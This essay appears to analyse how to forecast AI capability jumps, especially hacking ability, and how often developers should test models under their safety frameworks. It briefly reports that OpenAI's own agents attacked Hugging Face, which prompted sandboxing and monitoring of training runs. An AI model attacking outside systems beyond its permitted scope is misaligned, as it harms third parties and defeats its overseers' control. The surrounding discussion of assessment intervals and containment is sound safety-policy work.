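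OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra made significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. The two could have risen together because coding practice carried over to hacking or because OpenAI trained the model heavily on both, so Astra's results don't settle the attribution problem.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now less far behind the leading closed models. AISI found that the strongest one it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, and had not yet reached the level of Mythos, which was a much larger advance.

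## Whether a domain gain can be forecast before the training run

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded a prediction of how well it would write code. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the prediction came from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI tested them on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and fitted a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

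Here C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average covers all the problems in a group. The exact-match formula has the same form, with model size in place of compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

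The method works only for abilities that small models already have. OpenAI used only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are hard to measure and a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. An average of logarithms also differs from a benchmark score. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 3%.

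The small models also had to resemble GPT-4 in everything except scale. OpenAI added part of the GSM8K training set to GPT-4's pretraining data, and the model scored 92% on that benchmark, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5. Small models trained without that data would have been a poor guide to GPT-4's score.

### The MATH forecast

One forecast for mathematics was far too low. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had created the MATH benchmark, offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting the best score on it, which was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 30, 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. According to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), that score was in the far tail of their probability distribution.

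The forecasters weren't unusually cautious. Steinhardt had thought their predictions for MATH were aggressive. The contest website limited how much uncertainty they could express, but Samotsvety, a forecasting group without this limit, also underestimated progress. A score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

The record score came from Minerva, which Google announced on the last day of the forecast period. The forecast would have looked reasonable for PaLM, which scored 8.8% before the technical training that produced Minerva. Minerva scored 33.6%, or 50.3% when Google took the most common of many answers to each problem. The forecasters' main error was failing to anticipate a developer's decisions.

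Google knew its own plans, but it would still have had to choose an axis for its forecast. A straight line through the scores of the two smaller Minerva models predicts 34% for the largest when plotted against domain compute, which is almost exactly right, but 42% when plotted against total compute. The better axis is easy to pick once the result is known, so a smooth curve in a finished chart doesn't show that anyone could have predicted its next point.

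### From log-likelihood to a multiple-choice score

Rylan Schaeffer, the lead author of the mirage paper, later studied why benchmark scores are so much harder to predict than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation of multiple-choice scores in five families of open models. For each question, it has four steps:

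1. The model assigns a log-likelihood to the correct option.
2. Exponentiating this gives the option's probability among everything the model could write.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share.
4. Accuracy gives credit if that share is the largest, while the Brier score uses every option's share.

The first two steps depend only on the correct option, but the third also depends on the wrong ones. In this invented example, three models of increasing size answer the same four-option question:

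| Model | Log-likelihood of correct option | Its probability | Probabilities of wrong options | Correct option's share | Brier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −4.61 | 0.01 | 0.005, 0.005, 0.005 | 40% | 0.48 | Right |
| Medium | −3.22 | 0.04 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 | 33% | 0.71 | Wrong |
| Large | −1.83 | 0.16 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 | 67% | 0.15 | Right |

The log-likelihood rises by 1.39 each time, so a forecaster could easily extend the trend. But the medium model gets the question wrong because one wrong option has gained probability faster than the correct one. The Brier score, for which lower is better, also gets worse before it improves.

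Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability each step removes by correlating score with compute for every question. On a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood. Exponentiating did not change the rank correlations because it keeps the models in the same order. After the third step, the share fell to 40%. The Brier score made little further difference, and accuracy lowered the correlations again. A continuous metric can therefore remove an apparent jump without making the score predictable.

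Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model gives the correct option 40% of the probability on every question. If the three wrong options have 20% each, the model gets every question right, but if one of them has the full 60%, it gets every question wrong. The same average could therefore produce 100% or 0% accuracy, so a forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, which might help, but the spread around that trend covered several orders of magnitude.

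The HumanEval forecast may have worked partly because writing code has no fixed list of wrong options. Many hacking tasks would also lack such a list.

### How often the fits hold

Other researchers have tried to predict benchmark scores from pretraining loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, closely followed the smooth formula such forecasts assume. On the others, scores either fell with scale, changed direction, were noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

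Even a breakthrough that looks smooth in hindsight can be hard to predict from its early part. Suppose three models score 1%, 2% and 4%, with equal steps in compute between them. S-shaped curves with ceilings of 100% and 20% both fit these scores well. Five steps later, the score would be about 60% on the first curve and less than 20% on the second.

Changing the text used to measure loss can also change a forecast. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama looked better when they plotted the models' scores against loss on C4 text, but C4 looked better when they plotted the same scores against loss on computer code.

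Some trends also depended on how researchers ran the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models it tested covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look more regular with a wider range of models, so 39% is not a fixed limit on what researchers can predict.

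*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that pretraining loss corresponds closely to ability, even across different model designs and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Specialized training during pretraining changes the data, so a developer would need new small runs with the planned mixture before using loss to predict that mixture's effect.

### Fine-tuning weak models to predict stronger ones

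All of these fits need models that already score above the level of guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to use models that don't. They described accuracy on a task as a flat line that turns upward at a certain pretraining loss:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the level of guessing, A is the slope of the rise and E is the take-off point. When they fine-tuned the models on the task, accuracy took off at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved the take-off point further. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw a similar shift when they gave older models task training. Snell and colleagues used the shift to make forecasts with what they call an emergence law:

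E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants that the researchers estimate from the fine-tuning results. (C no longer means compute.) To predict when models without fine-tuning will take off, they set D to the small number of worked examples in the prompt. For illustration, suppose that k is 0.02, α is 1.5 and C is 1.80:

| Examples | Loss at which accuracy takes off |
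|---|---|
| 10,000, fine-tuning | 2.36 |
| 1,000, fine-tuning | 2.16 |
| 100, fine-tuning | 2.00 |
| 5, in the prompt only | 1.84 |

If the developer's best model has a loss of 1.95, none of its models can do the task without fine-tuning. But the developer can fine-tune its models to observe the first three take-off points, then use those points to estimate the fourth.

Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to check the predictions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted take-off point was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the more advanced checkpoints to find out how far ahead the method worked:

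| Benchmark | Longest successful forecast, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

Berti and colleagues consider this range a major limitation. If compute budgets grow fourfold a year, the best of these forecasts give about a year's notice, and a developer that increases compute tenfold in one step would exceed the range. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecast across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, though OpenAI's small models could already solve the problems.

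The margin of error is also wide in terms of compute. In a separate forecast for Meta's Llama 2, Snell and colleagues estimated that lowering the loss by 0.15 would require increasing the model from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. On that curve, an error of 0.1 in the loss could mean a nearly threefold error in model size, though many of their actual errors were much smaller. Even a precise forecast gives only the point where accuracy starts to rise, and the method was not designed to predict how high it will go.

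### Task data, checkpoints and a new training mixture

Fitting the emergence law requires suitable fine-tuning data. GSM8K has a training set, but MMLU has no official one, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured accuracy on its validation questions. Some of the most useful fine-tuning runs used only a few hundred examples. For hacking, an assessor might need hundreds of worked attacks, which would take a lot of work to write and be dangerous to share. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as the work of AI agents.

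The method also needs several models or checkpoints with different losses, and permission to fine-tune them. Checkpoints from a single training run are enough. Developers have both for their own models, but outside assessors usually don't for closed models.

A change in training data can make the forecast wrong even when an assessor has all the other information needed. The first two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their pretraining data, yet the second took off earlier on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, even though the researchers measured both versions' loss on the same separate text. The emergence law predicted the correct order for MMLU, but only because the researchers had fitted it separately to small models of each version. A fit to the first version alone would have predicted that the second would take off later than it did.

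Snell and colleagues' most ambitious forecast also depends on this condition. It concerns APPS, a difficult coding benchmark on which even the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept the same training data. They could not check the prediction, and they note that Meta had reportedly not optimized the data for coding. If Meta had added more code, a much smaller model might have gained the ability.

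A developer planning a specialized run could train small models on the new mixture and refit the scaling law. This could still fail if the domain has a critical mixing ratio that falls as models grow, because the small models might all be trained below it. But the fine-tuned models are useful even without extrapolation, because their scores are direct evidence of what a modest amount of specialized training can achieve today.

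### Hints in place of fine-tuning

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get measurable scores from weak models by making the test easier. They show the model part of a correct solution, or all of it with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger "teacher" model influences each token that the weaker one writes. Accuracy rose smoothly as they gave more help, even in models that scored near zero without it.

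Showing a model more of the solution had much the same effect as using more training compute, and each equal increase in the share shown matched a roughly constant multiple of compute. For example, suppose that showing another 20% of a solution's words helps as much as a tenfold increase in compute. If a small model scores 30% when shown 40% of the words, a model trained with 100 times as much compute should score about 30% without hints.

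In the main test, the researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to fit a formula that predicts a model's score from its training compute and the help it gets from a teacher's hints. They then predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times as much. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary fit to scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks they tested, using hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

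This is a much longer range than Snell and colleagues achieved, but the tests were retrospective because the large models already existed. The main comparison also left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, so it gives little evidence on false alarms, where the formula predicts an ability that never appears. As in OpenAI's forecast, each family used the same kind of training at every size, so a new domain mixture could again make the prediction wrong.

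Unlike fine-tuning, giving a model hints requires no separate training set, though researchers still need correct solutions to the test problems. An assessor could use hints on a known exploit by revealing some of its steps. The published tests cover school mathematics, competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Applying the method to long agent tasks remains a proposal.

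### Warning signs inside the model

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests looking for the internal mechanism behind an ability, which sometimes forms before the model's behavior changes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests this idea on induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue a repeated pattern. It uses an earlier internal change to forecast when induction heads will appear in each training run. The method gave no false alarms in 18 runs where the researchers had prevented the ability from developing, but that is too few runs to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%.

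Forecasts for individual runs are useful because timing can vary even when the model and data are the same. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained models from ten random starting points on a simple repetition task. All ten learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but at different times, and some smaller models never did. An internal signal could show which runs are about to succeed, but only after training has begun, and only if researchers already know which mechanism to look for. To forecast gains in hacking, they would first have to identify the mechanisms involved.

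### Forecasts of hacking scores

Dated predictions for Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, are the closest public test of forecasting a dangerous capability. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first compared six forecasting methods on past results and chose one that predicts a model's general ability from its release date, then its benchmark score from that ability. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

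One forecast for January 2026 was a Cybench score of 55% for a simple setup and 66% for the best one. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* describes a survey of 421 people, whose median Cybench forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%. The actual score was 82%. The survey was much closer on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with a forecast of 40% and a result of 40.7%.

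The coding forecasts, by contrast, were too high. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted the 87% score on SWE-bench Verified that Meserole cited, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%. The same general trend therefore overestimated progress in software engineering and underestimated it in hacking. Specialized cyber training could explain the underestimate, but the method also ignored the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer. Epoch AI adds that some survey participants had not extrapolated the existing trend and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

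A trend in general ability cannot show which domain a developer will emphasize next. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using a weighted combination of public benchmark scores, with different weights for biology and hacking, to predict how much a new model would help someone cause harm. The method would use slow human experiments on older models, but it also requires the new model's scores, so it cannot replace a forecast made before training.

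*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) offers a better design for testing forecasts of specialized training. The forecaster learns from 12 weaker models, then predicts how five stronger ones will behave after fine-tuning on data the forecaster was not trained on. In the study, the forecaster predicts undesirable behavior, but the same design could test predictions of hacking ability from a description of the planned training data.

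## What each reading implies for assessment intervals

Nobody can reliably forecast which domain a developer will emphasize next, so people who assess dangerous capabilities have to decide how long to rely on old test results. The assessment interval is the time, growth in compute or amount of training that may pass before they test again. Developers first set it with fixed numbers, but newer rules depend more on judgment and on a model's stage of development.

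### The first rules and why they changed

The earliest rules for assessment intervals used effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms and data as if they were extra training compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company's researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, introduced in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set the interval at a fourfold increase or three months. Anthropic also wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level.

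In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and some of them lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic concluded that the three-month schedule made its teams test often at the expense of testing well. It dropped the buffer because its methods could not confidently predict how much a sixfold increase would add to a model's capabilities. Anthropic saw little risk in this as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but wrote that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities with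 scale among the limitations of its misalignment analysis.

OpenAI changed its approach for a different reason. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it planned automated tests that it could run more frequently. When a model can improve substantially without much more compute, a doubling of compute is a poor signal for when to test again.

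### Rules in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has no compute trigger. Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic says the field is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the policy relies on detailed arguments about risk.

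Each Risk Report covers models up to a date that may fall 30 days before publication. A model that enters internal use just after that date could wait about seven months for its first Risk Report, unless Anthropic decides it needs a separate analysis. Of the policy's four capability thresholds, two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. None concerns hacking as such, so a leap limited to hacking might not lead to a separate analysis, although Anthropic also publishes test results in the system card for each new model. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

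OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in one of these areas must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model that reaches the Critical level must also have them during development. A test at the end of training is too late for the Critical level, because the model may already have reached that level inside the company's research systems.

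OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives as the main reasons an attack by the company's own agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company was still writing the framework that would make this a rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

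In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its fixed assessment intervals with a plan for early-warning tests. The alert threshold would be low enough to flag a model that might become dangerous before the next round of tests. It also planned to evaluate any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. In September 2025, it extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities.

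The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, combines light and full assessments. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to light evaluations at trigger points they choose and justify themselves. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computation a model uses to answer, or the tools it can use. For their most capable models, they also commit to updating their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code's safety margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, but companies decide its size.

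### A condition in months

We can compare these rules by expressing everything in months of trend progress. Suppose an assessor finds that a model is M months away from the level at which it needs stronger safeguards. M is the safety margin. The next assessment begins I months later. In the meantime, specialized training may add a gain worth G months of ordinary progress. Testing the model again and strengthening the safeguards takes another R months, during which ability keeps rising. The safeguards are ready in time if

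I + G + R ≤ M

so the longest safe interval is M − G − R.

The table illustrates this with a margin of 12 months and a response time of 2 months. The gains of 3, 7 and 13 months are the low, central and high estimates of Mythos Preview's lead in cyber ability. The last column assumes general progress runs at twice the old rate, so each calendar month uses up two months of margin.

| Off-trend gain (months) | Longest interval | Longest interval at twice the rate |
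|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 7 months | 2.5 months |
| 7 | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| 13 | None | None |

A gain of 13 months uses up the whole margin by itself, so even constant testing would find the problem too late.

The faster rate is a realistic possibility. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved at roughly twice the earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). For a gain of 3 months, that range allows intervals of 1 to about 5 months. The estimate is for general capability, and hacking ability could be improving at a different rate.

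The margin and response time in this illustration are invented. It also assumes that the trend continues, that the assessor measured the margin correctly, and that only one specialized run happens between assessments. Two runs that each added 3 months would use up 6 months of the margin. In the worst case, the whole gain arrives the day after an assessment.

Two months may be too short a response time. After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical level on September 1, so settling the classification took 25 days. Outside review can take much longer. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15, nearly four months earlier, had plausibly already crossed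 an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. If a developer pauses training while it responds, the model stops improving, so a gain of 7 months would allow an assessment interval of 5 months instead of 3.

Under this condition, Anthropic's original numbers left little room. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, threefold from extra computation and threefold from better algorithms. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months and a sixfold increase takes 9.8. A developer that waited for the full fourfold increase and then took two months to respond would have had 0.2 months left for an off-trend gain. Testing every three months would have left 4.8 months, and testing every six would have left 1.8 if Anthropic had kept the buffer.

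Shorter intervals also have a drawback, because a rushed test can underestimate a model's ability. Suppose testing every three months instead of every six causes an assessor to miss ability worth four months of progress. The shorter interval reduces the margin needed by three months, but the error increases it by four. Running frequent automated tests and occasional deeper ones partly avoids this problem, which is one advantage of the European code's combination of light and full evaluations.

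### If the scoring rule makes the leap

If steady improvement looks like a leap only because of the scoring rule, the off-trend gain is close to zero on the right scale. The full ten-month interval would then be safe, provided the assessor also measures the margin on that scale, because an all-or-nothing score can make the margin look much larger than it is.

Suppose that a task requires 50 correct tokens in a row and that a developer considers a model dangerous when it succeeds half the time. The model's per-token accuracy is 0.95, which gives a success rate of about 8%. Six months ago the success rate was about 0.6%. If it continues to rise by 7 points every six months, it will take about three years to reach 50%. But if the per-token loss continues to halve every six months, as it just did, the success rate will be 28% in six months and 53% in a year, and the model will cross the threshold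 after about 11 months. An assessor who extrapolated the success rate in a straight line would overestimate the time remaining by about two years.

Assessors can track a continuous metric on saved checkpoints between full assessments. They can calculate the probability a model assigns to known solutions, give partial credit for the steps of an attack, or run enough attempts to measure low success rates. If the metric rose faster than expected, they would bring the next full assessment forward.

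OpenAI has proposed something similar for judging general progress. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time and wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. But the Basque experiments showed that perplexity on general text can be a weak guide to ability, so a useful metric for hacking would have to measure the text or actions that make an attack succeed.

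Making many attempts at each task can be expensive. If one attempt at a hacking task costs just under $20, as each search of OpenBSD did, the 100,000 attempts that Hu and colleagues allowed per question would cost up to $2 million for a single task. Calculating the probability of a known solution is much cheaper, but it doesn't measure progress toward a solution that nobody has written down. Partial credit can also level off before a sudden gain, as it did on the Manufactoria puzzles.

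Assessors would still need the final all-or-nothing test, since a partly working exploit does no harm. The continuous metric gives the developer time to strengthen its safeguards, but the developer still has to strengthen them.

### If uncounted training makes the leap

A trigger based on total compute can miss specialized training almost completely. A fourfold trigger requires 300% more compute, while Minerva's technical training added only about 10%. A developer could run 29 specialized stages of that size in a row without reaching the trigger.

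Effective compute helps only if the adjustment reflects the right domain. If Minerva's effective compute included its gain of more than 67 times on the MATH benchmark, the fourfold trigger would go off immediately. An average over many subjects would barely change if only a few of them improved. The old rules also had a time limit, but it could leave up to six months between the specialized run and the next test.

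A more direct rule would require a new assessment when domain compute grows fourfold. Suppose that a domain received 1% of a model's training compute and that a specialized run adds another 10%, all of it in that domain. Total compute grows 1.1-fold, but domain compute grows elevenfold:

| Earlier share of compute in the domain | Growth in domain compute | Fourfold trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11-fold | Goes off |
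| 3% | 4.3-fold | Goes off |
| 5% | 3-fold | Does not go off |
| 20% | 1.5-fold | Does not go off |

The rule works when the domain received less than about 3.3% of the earlier compute. Exploit development could fall below that threshold, but programming in general probably doesn't. If coding practice carries over to hacking, as it may have with Mythos, a large coding run could greatly improve hacking ability without tripping either trigger. But counting all coding as cyber training would make the earlier share so large that even a run devoted entirely to exploits might look small.

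A minimum size for the run doesn't solve this either. The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to answer factual questions with a web browser. The fine-tuning used about 0.01% of the original training compute, but on one set of questions it helped as much as increasing that compute more than 13 times. Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools with about 0.1% of its original training compute, and the gain on several benchmarks was equivalent to increasing that compute more than 20 times. A rule sensitive enough to catch every run of this size would require an enormous number of tests.

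Assessors can measure some of the gain from specialized training, instead of guessing it, by fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task before they test it. Suppose an ordinary test gives a margin of 12 months, but after fine-tuning the margin is only 5. If further specialized training would add nothing, the longest interval is 5 − 2 = 3 months, the same as with a margin of 12 and an expected gain of 7. If fine-tuning adds nothing, the assessor can keep the interval at 12 − 2 = 10 months.

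If a developer later uses far more data or a better method than the assessor did, the real gain will be larger. The fine-tuned model would also be dangerous in itself, so the assessor would have to protect it as carefully as the most capable systems.

Outside assessors usually can't fine-tune closed models, but OpenAI has begun to provide more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work with internal resources that can include model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. With training data, assessors could count domain compute themselves. But the agreements focus on alignment and monitoring, and do not commit OpenAI to testing hacking ability at fixed intervals.

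Counting is harder still after a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone can specialize the model and nobody has to report it. Davidson and colleagues point out that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million in compute, which few organizations could afford, but many more can pay for fine-tuning. For models with released weights, the margin at release has to cover other people's later improvements, because the developer cannot take the weights back.

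### If the thresholds are real

If specialized training can produce a real departure from trend, even an accurate measure of how much training was done may not predict when one will happen. A developer would have to test after each specialized run and during long runs. A recent test or a small amount of compute would not justify skipping one.

Suppose a run will add 13 months' worth of ability, and the developer stops to test after each quarter of the run. If ability rises steadily, each quarter adds a little more than 3 months. If the model starts 12 months below the dangerous level, the developer can stop after the first or second test and strengthen its safeguards. But if the first three quarters add 2 months in total and the last adds 11, the model passes the dangerous level before the final test. More checkpoints would help if the rise took many training steps, but not if it still fell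 between two checkpoints. The recall experiments by Gu and colleagues and the Manufactoria runs suggest that both the data mixture and the length of training can matter, so passing a test halfway through a run is weak evidence that the model will pass at the end.

Zhao and colleagues found that chance also affects the outcome of training. A developer that reuses a recipe that previously produced a harmless model therefore still has to test the new one.

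For these reasons, a real threshold requires a wider margin. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, in which a developer adopts protective measures at a capability level below the one it considers hazardous. The buffer allows for improvements that the developer or others may make after the assessment. It would have to account for combinations of improvements as well as single ones. On two mathematics benchmarks, Minerva's technical training and majority voting together matched the gain from using more than 2,000 times as much compute, compared with more than 67 times for the training alone.

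At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, a gain of 5 times, which most of the surveyed enhancements exceeded, equals about 9 months of growth. A gain of 20 times equals about 16 months, and a gain of 67 times about 23. Adding two months to respond would make the buffer 11, 18 or 25 months, even if the developer tested constantly. These figures are probably too high for current frontier models, since the gains come from older models and from benchmarks that may have favored the enhancements. Even so, a buffer based on a sixfold increase in compute, or about 10 months at this rate, could be too small for a single specialized run.

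With such a buffer, developers would restrict models long before they were dangerous. If thresholds turned out to be rare, security researchers and other legitimate users would lose access for little benefit. Anthropic abandoned its own buffer because it could not justify a precise size, and today's methods provide little more basis for choosing one. Even the best forecasts by Snell and colleagues covered only about a fourfold increase in compute, roughly one of Anthropic's old intervals.

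A developer can also act on an expected gain before any model shows it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research allows this, because it applies if the company either observes AI doubling the rate of progress or expects it to. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest released model, dated the day before, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model itself had not met the threshold. This kind of rule can provide a margin before a break occurs, but its value depends on the accuracy of the company's forecast.

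In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes making early assessment a legal requirement. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block either step. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and alignment work, which is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Assessors can check before training that safeguards are ready, but they can't measure abilities the model doesn't have yet.

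### Choosing rules without knowing the cause

The table compares the rules under each explanation, using the same margin of 12 months and response time of 2.

| Rule | Scoring rule makes the leap | Uncounted training makes it | Thresholds are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test after fourfold growth in total compute | Safe if the growth takes no more than 10 months | Misses cheap specialized runs | Misses cheap specialized runs |
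| Test every six months | Safe | Safe for gains of up to 4 months | Safe for gains of up to 4 months |
| Test after fourfold growth in domain compute | Adds little | Catches large runs in small domains | Catches some runs, possibly after the break |
| Test after each specialized run | Adds little | Catches the gain | Catches the gain, possibly too late |
| Track continuous metrics | Gives early warning | Shows the gain as training proceeds | May give no warning |
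| Widen the margin | Restricts models early for little benefit | Covers training that nobody reported | Necessary for large breaks |

A rule based only on total compute is the hardest to defend, because it fails under two of the explanations. Testing after each substantial specialized run is useful under both, and only adds some extra tests if the gains come from the scoring rule. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a run when a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning almost continuously. Developers could handle this by testing at set points during long runs and before any checkpoint gets new tools or more users.

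Assessors could run a light automated test, with partial credit and repeated attempts, after every training run. A surprising result would trigger a full assessment, which would include fine-tuning or other careful preparation. Full assessments would also take place at least every few months, even if nothing unusual had happened. This schedule would catch both slow general progress and sudden specialized gains. It would also spare assessors from doing their most demanding work on every checkpoint, which was the problem with Anthropic's three-month rule.

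Developers can also contain a model until they have tested it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated the systems where models run code and limited their internet access. It began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and later extended this to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, and reports that the security changes significantly delayed its research. Containment can limit the damage from an unexpected ability during training, whatever produced it, but it can't limit the damage from a model whose weights are already public.

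Finally, developers could record how much training each domain received at every stage and keep the checkpoints. Assessors could then test the checkpoints under several scoring rules and compare the gains with the preceding training. If the gains from many specialized runs stayed below three months, that would support longer intervals. If a few runs produced much larger gains with little warning on any metric, developers would need wider margins, even if most of their runs had been uneventful.
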